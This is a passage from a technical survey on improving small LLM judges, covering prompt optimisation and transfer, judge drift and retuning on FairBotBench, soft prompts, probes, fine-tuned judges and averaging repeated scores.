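Dropbox also tried gemma-3-12b, which is a small model, this time with MIPROv2 as the optimiser. The old prompt produced a great deal of broken JSON:

| Prompt for gemma-3-12b | NMSE | Readable replies | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.88 | 498 | 358 |
| Tuned by MIPROv2 | 17.26 | 847 | 9 |

Repairing the format accounts for much of the improvement, and possibly all of it. If every malformed reply counted as an error of 100, the 358 malformed replies contributed 41.8 points to the original error. The average error among readable replies would then have risen from 8.7 before tuning (498 replies) to 16.4 after it (847 replies), perhaps because the newly readable replies concerned harder documents. But "fully wrong" could instead mean the largest miss possible for that item, which is only two rating points if the annotator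 gave a 3. If the average penalty for a malformed reply was below about 89, the readable scores improved too.

The choice of error measure also affects the share of the gap closed. With gpt-oss-120b as the large judge, and assuming that both models scored the same pairs, Gemma has a $G_1$ of 78% and a $G_2$ of 67%. These shares mostly reflect that Gemma returned valid JSON more often under the new prompt. With a penalty of 100 per malformed reply, Gemma's readable replies under the old prompt had about the same error as gpt-oss-120b's, so there was no gap in judgement to close on those replies, though the malformed ones may have concealed one.

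Dropbox decided that Gemma was too weak for the uses that need the best quality. Gemma's tuned NMSE of 17.26 supports this, because a program that always answered 3 would have a lower NMSE, 12.5 under the formula above, if annotators used all five scores equally often. The real mix of scores is probably less even, and a mix with many 1s and 5s would raise the program's error to as much as 25.

A team in the same position could first use constrained decoding to rule out broken JSON. Any remaining errors would then be errors of judgement, which the team could use its labels to reduce. It also makes sense to report the share of malformed replies separately from the error on readable ones, because a combined figure can hide inaccurate scoring by a judge that always writes valid JSON.

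### Small edits to a judge in use

Dropbox was more cautious with the o3 judge because several systems depended on its behaviour. People explained its largest errors and condensed each explanation into a one-line rule. DSPy could only choose which rules to add to the existing prompt. One rule takes at least a point off documents more than a year old unless they are clearly evergreen. If a rule causes new errors, engineers can find and remove it. The approach also suits small judges that do worse with long prompts, since the search can drop every rule that doesn't help.

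Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, describe later work on the judges for Dash's chat agent. Annotators added failure codes, such as stale evidence or missing context, to their scores and notes. The codes help engineers correct one kind of error at a time. Dropbox then used the tuned judges to improve the agent's prompt, and incomplete answers fell by 26%. This is only indirect evidence about the judges, because they don't report how often the judges agreed with people before and after tuning.

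### Which parts of a prompt still work on another model

Dropbox's experience with the o3 prompt seems to be common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, found that a prompt written for one model often does much worse on another than a prompt optimised for the second model. They call this loss "model drifting". However, a reused prompt can do worse than an optimised one and still beat an untuned one.

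Prompts moved to another model sometimes do better than an untuned prompt and sometimes worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts among eleven models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and the result changed when the two models in a pair swapped roles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 moves between models raised accuracy on chess puzzles and 16 lowered it. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev 1.13 helped all seven others, including the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.5% to 17.6%.

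The chess study also cites earlier work in which prompts from small models transferred to larger ones, while prompts from large models did worse on smaller ones. A team that moves to a smaller model for a cheaper judge is making the less successful kind of transfer. Biskupski and Kleber found that most small judges can't use extra guidance, which may be one reason. A prompt that engineers have extended for years on a large model may therefore be a poor starting point.

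Some parts of a prompt transfer between models more easily than others. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) adapted Amazon's prompts for extracting product details, such as the size of a laptop screen, to other models. They kept the task rules word for word and searched only over the output structure and each model's formatting conventions, rejecting any candidate that produced invalid JSON. On Nova Lite, one of Amazon's own models, F1 rose from 75.1 with a standard prompt to 76.5, while a prompt that experts had adapted by hand scored 76.6. Most searches finished within 8 to 13 trials. They didn't test whether rewriting the rules for each model would have helped further.

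*APO-DD* (2026) found a similar difference on another task, sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations. It tuned prompts for Qwen3.5-9B and ran them unchanged on Gemma-4-12B. Prompts with tuned task instructions beat the starting prompt in every case but one, where tuning had changed nothing. Prompts that changed how the chat was laid out mostly did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma, although they had helped Qwen.

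None of these four tasks involves judging. For judges, the estimates by Wen and colleagues show how far two models differ in the prompt settings that suit them, again in hundredths of a correlation above or below the average choice:

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of 1–3 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Scale of 1–10 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Scale of 1–100 | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| Order: task, rules, item | +1.1 | +0.2 |
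| Order: task, item, rules | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| No reference answer written by the judge | +9.0 | +5.5 |

For both models, the settings to avoid are a coarse scale and a reference answer written by the judge. The best scale and order differ between the models, but by less than the estimates vary between tasks. It is therefore reasonable to carry over the old settings and use the labels to adjust what is more likely to need changing, such as the output format, the number of demonstrations and the wording that sets how strict the judge is.

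### The same criterion on new data

Wen and colleagues also moved prompts between datasets while keeping the judge, Qwen2.5-14B. They took the best prompt for a criterion on one dataset, such as the coherence of news summaries, and used it for the same criterion on another, such as the coherence of stories. Over eight such moves, the average correlations with human scores were:

| Prompt | Average correlation |
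|---|---|
| Hand-written starting prompt | 0.460 |
| Tuned on the other dataset | 0.537 |
| Tuned on the same dataset | 0.576 |

The eight moved prompts kept about two thirds of the gain, and all of them beat the starting prompt. This is encouraging for teams whose data changes, but the search mostly changed general settings, such as the scale and the order of the parts. These settings depend less on the data than a rule about refund deadlines or old documents does.

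### FairBotBench

The data a deployed judge sees can change gradually, with nothing to mark the change. Kleinkop and colleagues use the term judge drift for a fixed judge that agrees less and less with the human scoring policy as its cases change. They studied it on *FairBotBench* (2025), a collection of 600 shopping conversations in German and English. Its makers generated neutral conversations of different lengths, turned them into more problematic versions and varied the language. People then scored the chatbot's responses from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

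*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) reports that three annotators rated each response. In the English data, bias scores centre on 3, personalisation scores on 2 and 3, and toxicity scores on 4 and 5. The best score on every criterion is 5, which for toxicity means "not toxic at all".

Small judges easily get this wrong. The study is mainly about soft prompts (trained vectors placed before the text), but it also compares two ordinary prompts on four small models. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 on toxicity. Reversing all its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39, so it was partly using the scale in reverse. With the longer guidelines written for the annotators, its alpha was 0.64. Qwen 3.5 9B rose from −0.40 to 0.76. Its alpha was low with the short rubric because that rubric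 led it to give nearly everything a 1 or a 2.

The longer guidelines helped all four models on toxicity but had mixed effects on the other two criteria. They could also change which model scored higher. On personalisation, Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored 0.22 with the short rubric and the 9B version scored −0.13, but the 9B version scored higher with the guidelines. A team that compares judges with a single prompt may reject a model that would do better with a different one.

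### PromptOps

In their PromptOps experiments, Kleinkop and colleagues had judges score chatbot responses for bias in streams of 500 turns. After each verdict, the system received the average human score for that turn. It retuned the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the turns seen so far. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4 26B compressed to about four bits per weight to run on modest hardware. A larger model, GPT-5.4, was the expert that helped write new prompts.

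The experiments tested five methods, alone and in combination: GEPA, SIMBA, rewriting only the rubric, and two ways of choosing demonstrations. A first round on unshifted data compared 23 configurations per judge, and six per judge went on to the main test. In the main test, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214, between two scheduled retunings, but the human scoring policy stayed the same throughout. In one type of stream, for example, the low scores came first.

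The table shows the percentage reduction in mean absolute error, relative to the untuned prompt, for some of these configurations in the low-first streams. Each figure is the median of three streams.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Right after it | After one retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric | 58 | −12 | 11 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then demonstrations | 51 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
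| GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA then rubric | 58 | 7 | 5 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B, rubric | 59 | −11 | 16 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B, demonstrations | 40 | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 26B, SIMBA | 59 | 31 | 46 | 51 |

Right after the shift, some tuned prompts did worse than the untuned one. With a rewritten rubric, GPT-5.4-nano's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66. The untuned prompt's error fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 on the same items, so the new cases weren't simply harder. Part of the earlier gain must have come from matching how often people gave each score. A rubric tuned on mostly low scores can make a judge score low in general, which stops working when high scores become more common. Kleinkop and colleagues also think the rubrics had become too specialised, but they haven't shown that this was the cause.

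Gemma's error was steadier with demonstrations, staying between 0.53 and 0.57 in every interval of these streams. Rewritten rubrics gave lower error before the shift but much higher error after it. A team that expects its data to change might accept a slightly higher error now for a prompt whose error changes less later.

By the end, all twelve configurations beat the untuned prompt again. In the low-first streams, the best final error was 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.47 for Gemma. The untuned prompt's error at that point, calculated from the percentages, was about 0.7 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.9 for Gemma, so tuning brought the small open model level with the cheap proprietary one. Each final error is the best of six configurations on only three streams, so luck probably lowered both.

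The experiment does not show how either judge compares with a large one, because GPT-5.4 wrote prompts but never judged. There is therefore no large judge's score from which to compute $G_1$ or $G_2$. Janusko and colleagues ran two other hosted models on FairBotBench, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, but with different prompts and on a different selection of turns.

### When to retune and on which labels

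Retuning once after a change may not be enough. In another type of stream, the rubric method raised GPT-5.4-nano's error to 1.10 right after the shift and to 1.33 after the next retuning, about twice the untuned prompt's error, before it fell to 0.44. The choice of labels probably explains the delay. Each retuning learned from the turns since the previous one and selected prompts on the batch before that. At item 265, half of the turns it learned from came after the shift, but it selected prompts on items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so it chose the prompt that worked best on the old data. A team that retunes because its data has changed most needs recent labels in the selection set.

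Kleinkop and colleagues also tested a trigger in place of the fixed schedule, using GPT-5.4-nano in the low-first streams. The trigger starts a retuning when the average error over the latest labels reaches a threshold. With a window of 20 labels and a threshold of 0.4, the rubric method's error over the whole stream was 0.47, down from 0.53 on the fixed schedule. GEPA's was 0.49, down from 0.55 or 0.59 (the paper gives both figures). With the least sensitive setting, a window of 50 labels and a threshold of 0.6, the rubric method did slightly worse than on the fixed schedule.

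Much of this gain may come from retuning more often. Few tuned prompts had an error below 0.4 for long, so that threshold starts a new search almost every time the window fills. A window of 20 labels is also noisy. If the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 20 labels has a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.07 over 50 labels. A rise from 0.40 to 0.65 would usually show up within 20 labels, but a rise to 0.50 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

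These experiments also had far more feedback than most teams get. Every turn came with an immediate average of three human scores, or 1,500 scores per stream. A team that labels one answer in twenty would wait 400 answers to fill a window of 20. It could shorten the wait by tracking a signal that needs no labels, such as how often the judge gives each score. A sudden change in those frequencies is a good reason to label a fresh sample, though it doesn't prove that agreement has fallen.

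The best optimiser may also change with the model. In the first round of tests, only the small and medium versions of rubric rewriting offered a good trade-off between error and token use on both judges. For Gemma, a medium-sized version of SIMBA had the lowest final error in all three types of shifted stream. It used about 19 million tokens per stream in the first round, while a larger version used 26 million and did no better. A team that moves to a new model should therefore compare optimisers again rather than reuse the one it chose for the old model.

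Old labels can still be useful, depending on what changed. If only the mix of cases is different, as in PromptOps, the old scores are still right, and the team can add new labels and weight the whole set to match the current mix. If the annotators now apply different rules, a judge optimised on the old labels will follow the wrong policy. The team can check for this with little effort by having annotators regrade about 20 old items without seeing the earlier scores, and allowing for the usual disagreement between two gradings.

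## What training on thousands of labels adds

A small judge's scores may differ from people's because the model can't detect the qualities people are judging, or because it detects them but scores them differently. Prompt optimisation can't show which is the cause, because a poor result may only mean that the search missed a better prompt. Training on thousands of labels is a stronger test. If agreement stays low even then, the model probably can't detect those qualities. Much of the ability was probably already there if agreement rises a lot while the model's weights stay frozen.

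### How a soft prompt works

Janusko and colleagues ran this test on FairBotBench, the shopping conversations that people scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector. A soft prompt is a series of extra vectors placed before those of the text. They correspond to no words, so training can give them any values. Training looks for the soft prompt $P$ that minimises

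$$\text{Loss}(P) = \sum_{t=1}^{k}\log\frac{1}{q_P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Here $q_P$ is the probability the frozen model gives to a token when the soft prompt $P$ comes first, and $x$ is the text input, which contains the rubric and the turn to judge. The tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the correct reply, which is the rounded average of the human scores followed by an end marker. The loss is large when the judge gives the human score a low probability. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while a probability of 0.8 adds 0.2.

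Soft prompts are trained with a gradient, which text optimisers don't have, so every labelled example gives a direction in which to move each number in $P$. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most models behind a vendor's interface. People also can't read a soft prompt, and each one is trained for one particular model.

Janusko and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt of 32 vectors for each criterion on each of four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, each prompt has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion frozen weights. They trained on 9,615 chatbot turns and tested on 1,941 others. Each label averages three people's scores, so the training set contains almost 29,000 human scores per criterion.

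### Inverted and collapsed scales

For two of the worst judges, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the short rubric with the annotators' full guidelines was enough to raise Krippendorff's alpha on toxicity from negative to clearly positive.

The short rubric is easy to misread. It defines a toxicity rating from 1 to 5, but 5 means the response isn't toxic. A model that assumes higher numbers mean more toxicity will score backwards, as Llama 3.1 8B partly did. The guidelines define the scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). That line may explain much of the improvement, but Janusko and colleagues tested the guidelines only as a whole.

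The Qwen models' scores had instead collapsed to mostly 1s and 2s on bias and toxicity. Alpha drops sharply when a judge's scores collapse to the end of the scale far from people's scores. Suppose people's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the judge always answers 1. With squared distances, the average disagreement on an item is $2^2 + 0.8^2 = 4.64$, while two scores drawn at random from the judge's and people's scores combined disagree by 2.64 on average. Alpha is then $1 - 4.64/2.64 \approx -0.76$. A judge that always answered 3 would be just as uninformative, but its alpha would be 0.

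Trained soft prompts raised the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. By the calculation above, about half of the rise on bias only brings the judge level with a program that always gives the average score, but the other half is still a large gain for a model with fewer than a billion parameters.

### What the soft prompts added to the text

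The soft prompts beat the short rubric for every model on every criterion, and they also beat the guidelines. For Llama 3.1 8B on toxicity, alpha was −0.54 with the short rubric, 0.64 with the guidelines and about 0.75 with a soft prompt, so the guidelines alone gave about nine tenths of the improvement. Training probably mattered more on bias and personalisation, where the guidelines didn't help reliably. The line between a 2 and a 3 for personalisation is hard to put into words, but thousands of labelled examples show where annotators draw it.

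Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria. Even the 0.8B model beat both GPT models on personalisation. Llama 3.2 1B scored below both on every criterion.

The comparison gives the small models an advantage, because the hosted models got no training or guidelines, only the short rubric that had misled the local judges. By the measures used for prompts, Qwen 9B's $G_1$ would be above 100%, but $G_2$ is unknown because nobody tuned the hosted judges. Janusko and colleagues also tried two starting points for each soft prompt, random vectors and the vectors of a short instruction, and reported whichever did better on the test set. This matters little for Qwen 9B, whose alpha had a standard deviation of at most 0.015 over three training runs, but more for Llama 3.2 1B, where the standard deviation reached 0.09.

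One control experiment helps to explain the gains. Janusko and colleagues put random, untrained vectors before the text. These sometimes improved the worst judges, although the results varied widely between sets of vectors. If meaningless input can shift a judge away from a collapsed scale, the collapse is weak evidence about what the model understands. Trained vectors did better in nearly all cases, so the labels mattered too.

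In the other experiment, they removed the rubric and left only the soft prompt. Qwen 9B's alpha rose slightly on all three criteria, by 0.03 to 0.08, so its soft prompt had captured the whole task. The rise may come from a change in how they read the scores, because this version took the most probable of the five digits as the score instead of letting the model write freely. Llama 8B did need the rubric, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58 without it.

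A soft prompt could also improve agreement by learning how often people give each score. To check this, Janusko and colleagues tested the toxicity prompts on ToxiGen, a set of 940 isolated statements with human toxicity scores. Agreement improved for all four models, but the best alpha was only 0.62, for Qwen 9B, and Llama 8B reached 0.41. Three of the four untuned judges had alphas below zero, again with the short rubric, so some of the improvement may come from using the scale in the right direction.

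The results suggest that these small models could already recognise most of what the annotators were rating. However, a judge can rate rudeness, stereotypes and the use of a customer's profile by reading the text, without having to solve a problem, so the study provides little evidence about judging hard reasoning.

### Signals inside the model

Probes test for hidden ability more directly. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a score from the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four frozen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The items were solutions to mathematics and science problems. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, had scored each solution from 1 to 5 for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy.

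When prompted, the small models did very badly. Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 of 18% and Qwen3-1.7B had 15% when judging the logic of solutions to competition mathematics. If these figures refer to the five-point scale, random guessing would have done about as well. Probes typically reached 50% to 60% on the five-point scale and 80% to 90% when they only had to separate good solutions from poor ones. Most of the training sets had fewer than 100 examples per score, far fewer than the soft prompts used.

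This shows that the activations contain information missing from a written verdict, but not that a 0.6-billion-parameter model can check a proof. The target was DeepSeek-V3's judgement, which a probe could predict partly from superficial signs of quality, such as a clear layout.

*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) compares how well probes and written judgements match human labels of documents' relevance to queries. Whether probes or written judgements agree better with people depends on the model, and the pattern changes when a model gives too many high grades. This fits the FairBotBench results, where the judges with the most distorted scales had the most to gain. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also concludes that probes can recover abilities that miscalibrated output hides.

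### Early fine-tuned judges

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can teach a judge more than a soft prompt can. In 2023 and 2024, several groups fine-tuned open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and reported results close to GPT-4's. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these models on one another's data.

JudgeLM-7B matched 82% of the labels on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84%. On conversations with several turns, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 67%. On pairs where the worse answer was more polished, it chose the right answer only 23% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller, on the same data, and it reached 81% on JudgeLM's test set. They conclude that fine-tuning had turned these judges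 into classifiers for one task.

The judges had also largely stopped responding to prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before the verdict, both kept to their old output format. Adding demonstrations lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82% to 69%, though this evidence is weaker because demonstrations also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on another test set, from 76% to 65%. Still, a team that fine-tunes a judge may not be able to correct it later by adding a sentence to the prompt.

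### What newer fine-tuned judges gain

Newer methods vary the training data to avoid this problem. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, trained judges on tasks from 45 datasets, each item with its own rubric, so that the judge learns to apply whatever rubric it is given. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote an explanation for each of 20,000 items. Anugraha and colleagues kept the 14,000 on which its verdict matched the label. They publish scores for the untuned models too, which shows what the training added:

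| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 → 75.2 | 74.1 → 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 80.6 | 81.8 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 → 81.4 | 82.7 → 88.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5 → 84.0 | 88.7 → 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untuned | 78.8 | 89.3 |

The older and smaller models gained most. Qwen3-4B overtook DeepSeek-R1 on RM-Bench and closed 76% of the gap on RewardBench, as measured by $G_1$. Qwen3-8B's largest gains on RM-Bench were in code (61.0 to 75.9) and mathematics (80.5 to 93.2). By contrast, Auto-Rubric's criteria had hardly helped Qwen3-32B with mathematics on RewardBench 2.

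Part of the gain from training in the *R3* experiments may be reasoning ability that the untuned Qwen3-8B already had, and that a different set-up would also have brought out. In the evaluation by Xie and colleagues, an untuned Qwen3-8B scored 86.9 on RM-Bench, more than the trained version scored in the *R3* experiments, though the two set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Fine-tuning can also make a judge worse. Anugraha and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen3-14B with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The untuned model scored 81.5 on RM-Bench, and training on the full data raised this to 83.5. The score fell below the untuned model's when they chose the training items at random instead of for variety (77.0), left out the rubrics (76.3) or left out the reasoning (71.2). Even the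 full method lowered accuracy in judging whether summaries were faithful to their source, from 75.9% to 66.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Newer judges need less training data. Prometheus, an early judge, was trained on 100,000 examples and FLAMe on more than five million, but a version of the *R3* judge trained on 4,000 did almost as well on RewardBench as one trained on 14,000. More data also doesn't guarantee a better judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that Prometheus and another specialised judge, Selene, did no better than general-purpose models.

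Fine-tuned judges aren't always much more consistent than the models they come from. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares two fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter judges, M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM, with Qwen2.5-3B, an untuned model of the same size. M-Prometheus's inconsistency score was 54% lower than the untuned model's, but JudgeLRM's was only 3% lower.

Most of these training examples come from public datasets, and language models wrote many of the explanations. A team can therefore use such a judge without labelling anything, but the judge won't have been trained on the team's scoring policy. The team would have to add that through a prompt or further training on its own labels.

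### Training on hard reasoning

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing evidence on hard reasoning. Its judges compared a right and a wrong solution to a difficult mathematics problem, both written by the same model. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the right solution in both orders, so random verdicts would score 25%. The judges were trained on 70,000 examples with explanations by GPT-4o, both to imitate correct verdicts and, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), to favour a correct verdict over a wrong one on the same item.

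Singh and colleagues also wanted to know how judges age. They trained one version of each judge on solutions by older, weaker models and another on solutions by newer, stronger ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the newer models' solutions to problems that were not in the training data:

| Judge | Untrained | Trained on older models' solutions | Trained on newer models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
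| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.0 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Training roughly doubled the accuracy of the 8B judges and made them far more accurate than an untrained model three times their size. With 10,000 training examples, Ministral-8B's accuracy on knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro rose from 25.7% to 47.1%.

These large gains don't prove that the models learned to do harder mathematics. The untrained 8B judges scored close to 25%, so a preference for one position may have cost them many points. Singh and colleagues also prompted the judges for a JSON verdict without asking for reasoning first, whereas the training examples included explanations. A better prompt might have recovered some of the gain, but they didn't try one. After training, the 24B judge still failed on 29% of the pairs and the 8B judges on about 40%.

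### How fine-tuned judges age

Judges trained on older models' solutions are less accurate when they grade newer models' solutions, but so are untrained judges. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the trained judges lost 1 to 6 points of accuracy and the untrained judges lost 3 to 5, with an average loss of about 3.5 points in both groups. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' loss as evidence that fine-tuned judges aren't future-proof, but the newer solutions are evidently harder for untrained judges too.

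A fairer measure of ageing is how much a judge would gain from up-to-date training data. The judges in the table would have gained 4 to 8 points, so even with outdated data they kept 76% to 87% of the benefit of training. Judges trained on newer models' solutions did about as well on older models' solutions as judges trained on the older ones, scoring between 3 points lower and 2 points higher.

Continuing to train an old judge takes less compute than training one from scratch, but it seems to work less well. With DPO alone, an extra round on the newer solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B from 33.9% to 37.2% on new problems, while training from scratch gave 40.9%. The extra round didn't improve Ministral-8B, whereas training from scratch added 4 points. Singh and colleagues' published scores for new problems don't support their claim that the advantage of starting from scratch nearly disappears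 for two of the three models.

New questions caused a larger drop than new models. The judges trained on newer solutions scored 6 to 10 points lower on new problems than on new solutions to problems from the training set. Here the untrained judges showed almost no difference, so the drop comes from training. The judges had probably memorised something about the training problems, perhaps the answers. This could help a team that always grades the same questions, but a team that expects new ones has to keep whole questions out of the training data when it measures agreement. Testing on new answers to old questions would overstate how well the judge agrees on new questions.

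### Prompt optimisation and training on the same labels

The fairest comparison would apply a prompt optimiser and a training method to the same small judge, using the same human labels. None of these studies does this, though several come close. Janusko and colleagues used the same models and test items for text and soft prompts, but the text was guidelines that people had written for other people, and no optimiser adapted them to a model. An optimised text could have closed more of the gap with the soft prompts.

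*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested both demonstrations and training on the same three families of judges, using human ratings as the standard. The frozen judges saw up to three human-rated demonstrations for each language and criterion. Others were fine-tuned and then trained with DPO, which the paper describes as the dominant signal among the changes to the weights. A fixed rule chose the demonstrations, favouring short examples and a mix of scores, so the paper tested the use of a few examples, not prompt optimisation.

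On tasks other than judging, prompt optimisation has sometimes beaten training the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperformed the reinforcement learning method GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with a similar result against a version of GRPO that could change all the weights. Those tasks came with detailed written feedback, which GEPA can use and GRPO can't. GEPA would lose that advantage if it had only human scores without comments.

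FairBotBench allows another rough comparison. In streams without a shift, Kleinkop and colleagues tuned prompts on at most 417 turns and reached a mean absolute error of about 0.48 with GPT-5.4-nano and 0.50 with Gemma 4 26B. Both errors fall within the range for the soft prompts, 0.35 to 0.82 depending on the model and the criterion, although the soft prompts were trained on 9,615 turns, at least 23 times as many. But the studies used different judges and different selections of turns, and they may have measured error differently. Kleinkop and colleagues compared whole-number scores with unrounded human averages, which whole numbers can rarely match exactly. Janusko and colleagues trained on rounded averages, and if they also measured error against these, their judges could reach zero error.

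## Averaging, reference answers and checklists

A team with 40 labels can't use training methods that need thousands, and a better prompt can't make a judge's scores consistent on close calls or supply facts it lacks. Some of these problems have simpler remedies that need no training. Averaging several scores reduces random variation, and a reference answer supplies missing knowledge. If a criterion is too complex for a small judge to apply at once, a checklist can split it into yes-or-no questions.

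### Averaging repeated scores

Suppose a judge's score for an answer equals the human score plus a constant bias $b$ and a random error that changes from run to run, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the random errors are independent, the average of $k$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term. If a judge is half a point too lenient on average (a bias of 0.5) and $\sigma$ is 1, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 1.12 points for one score and 0.61 for the average of eight. It never falls below 0.5, however many scores are averaged.

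Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, leaving out the questions with several good answers. The judge scored each of four responses separately from 1 to 10. An item counted as correct only if the right response had the highest average, with no other response level with it. The judges were GPT-5.4 and its two cheap-tier versions, mini and nano, with their reasoning modes off. Accuracy in per cent was:

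| Judge | 1 score | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| Mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Full | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |

Averaging eight scores added 9.8 points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano, with about 70% of each gain coming from the first three scores. Nano's average of eight scores does almost as well as a single score from the full model, so nano's $G_1$ is 98%. When both judges average eight scores, the full model improves too, so $G_2$ is 48% for nano and 67% for mini.

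The results by category show which part of nano's shortfall was noise:

| Category | Nano, 1 score | Nano, 8 scores | Full, 1 score | Full, 8 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 45.6 | 67.9 | 76.4 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 45.1 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| Staying on topic | 51.0 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 81.8 |
| Safety | 74.9 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 92.1 |
| Precise instructions | 26.3 | 42.4 | 34.0 | 44.7 |

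When both models average eight scores, nano is still 19 points behind on factual accuracy and 14 on mathematics, but only 2 to 7 points behind in the other categories. The remaining gap is largest where a judge has to know a fact or solve a problem.

Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. Two responses often get the same whole-number score, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. The full model tied on 20.4% of items with one score and on 4.5% with eight. If a random pick among the tied responses were right a quarter to half of the time, breaking ties at random would cut the full model's gain from 9.8 points to between 2 and 6. Fewer ties help a judge that has to pick the best of several answers, but a judge that scores single answers on a human scale has no ties to break, so it may gain less.

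Averaging also helps only if the scores vary. With the temperature at 0, averaging eight scores raised the full model's accuracy only from 72.5% to 77.1%. The gain shows that this model's output isn't fully repeatable even at a temperature of 0.

Eight scores from the full model cost only five times as much as one, because the vendor charges for the prompt only once. Eight scores from mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model, and eight from nano cost 0.4 times as much. The study included no open-weight judges. Judges that reason at length may gain less from averaging, since the reasoning itself could make their scores more consistent.

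### A one-sentence criterion

Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the prompt for each category. For mathematics, they told the judge to check that the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They finalised the sentences before collecting any data, so they couldn't tune the wording to the results.

With one score, the criterion raised the full model's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points. With eight scores averaged, the criterion also raised the full model from 81.5% to 83.6% and mini from 79.2% to 81.5%. Mini with the criterion therefore matched the full model without it, at about a quarter of the cost.

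The criterion reduced ties between responses but didn't make repeated scores for the same response more alike. This suggests it helped the judge tell good responses from bad ones, which averaging alone can't do. Xie and colleagues' rubric also kept its advantage however many votes the judge had.

Adding a scored example to the prompt raised the full model's accuracy by 1 to 2 points when the model gave a single score, but any gain with eight scores was no larger than chance could explain. The model itself had scored the example, so the example could help it use the scale more consistently but couldn't convey a human scoring policy the way a labelled demonstration can.

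Even a sensible sentence can lower a judge's accuracy. With eight scores, the mathematics criterion reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%, a loss of about 25 of the 183 problems, although the model's overall accuracy rose slightly. Such a sentence takes a minute to write and needs no labels, so it is a good baseline for an optimised prompt, but a team should still test it on its own judge. The team also has to know which category each item belongs to.

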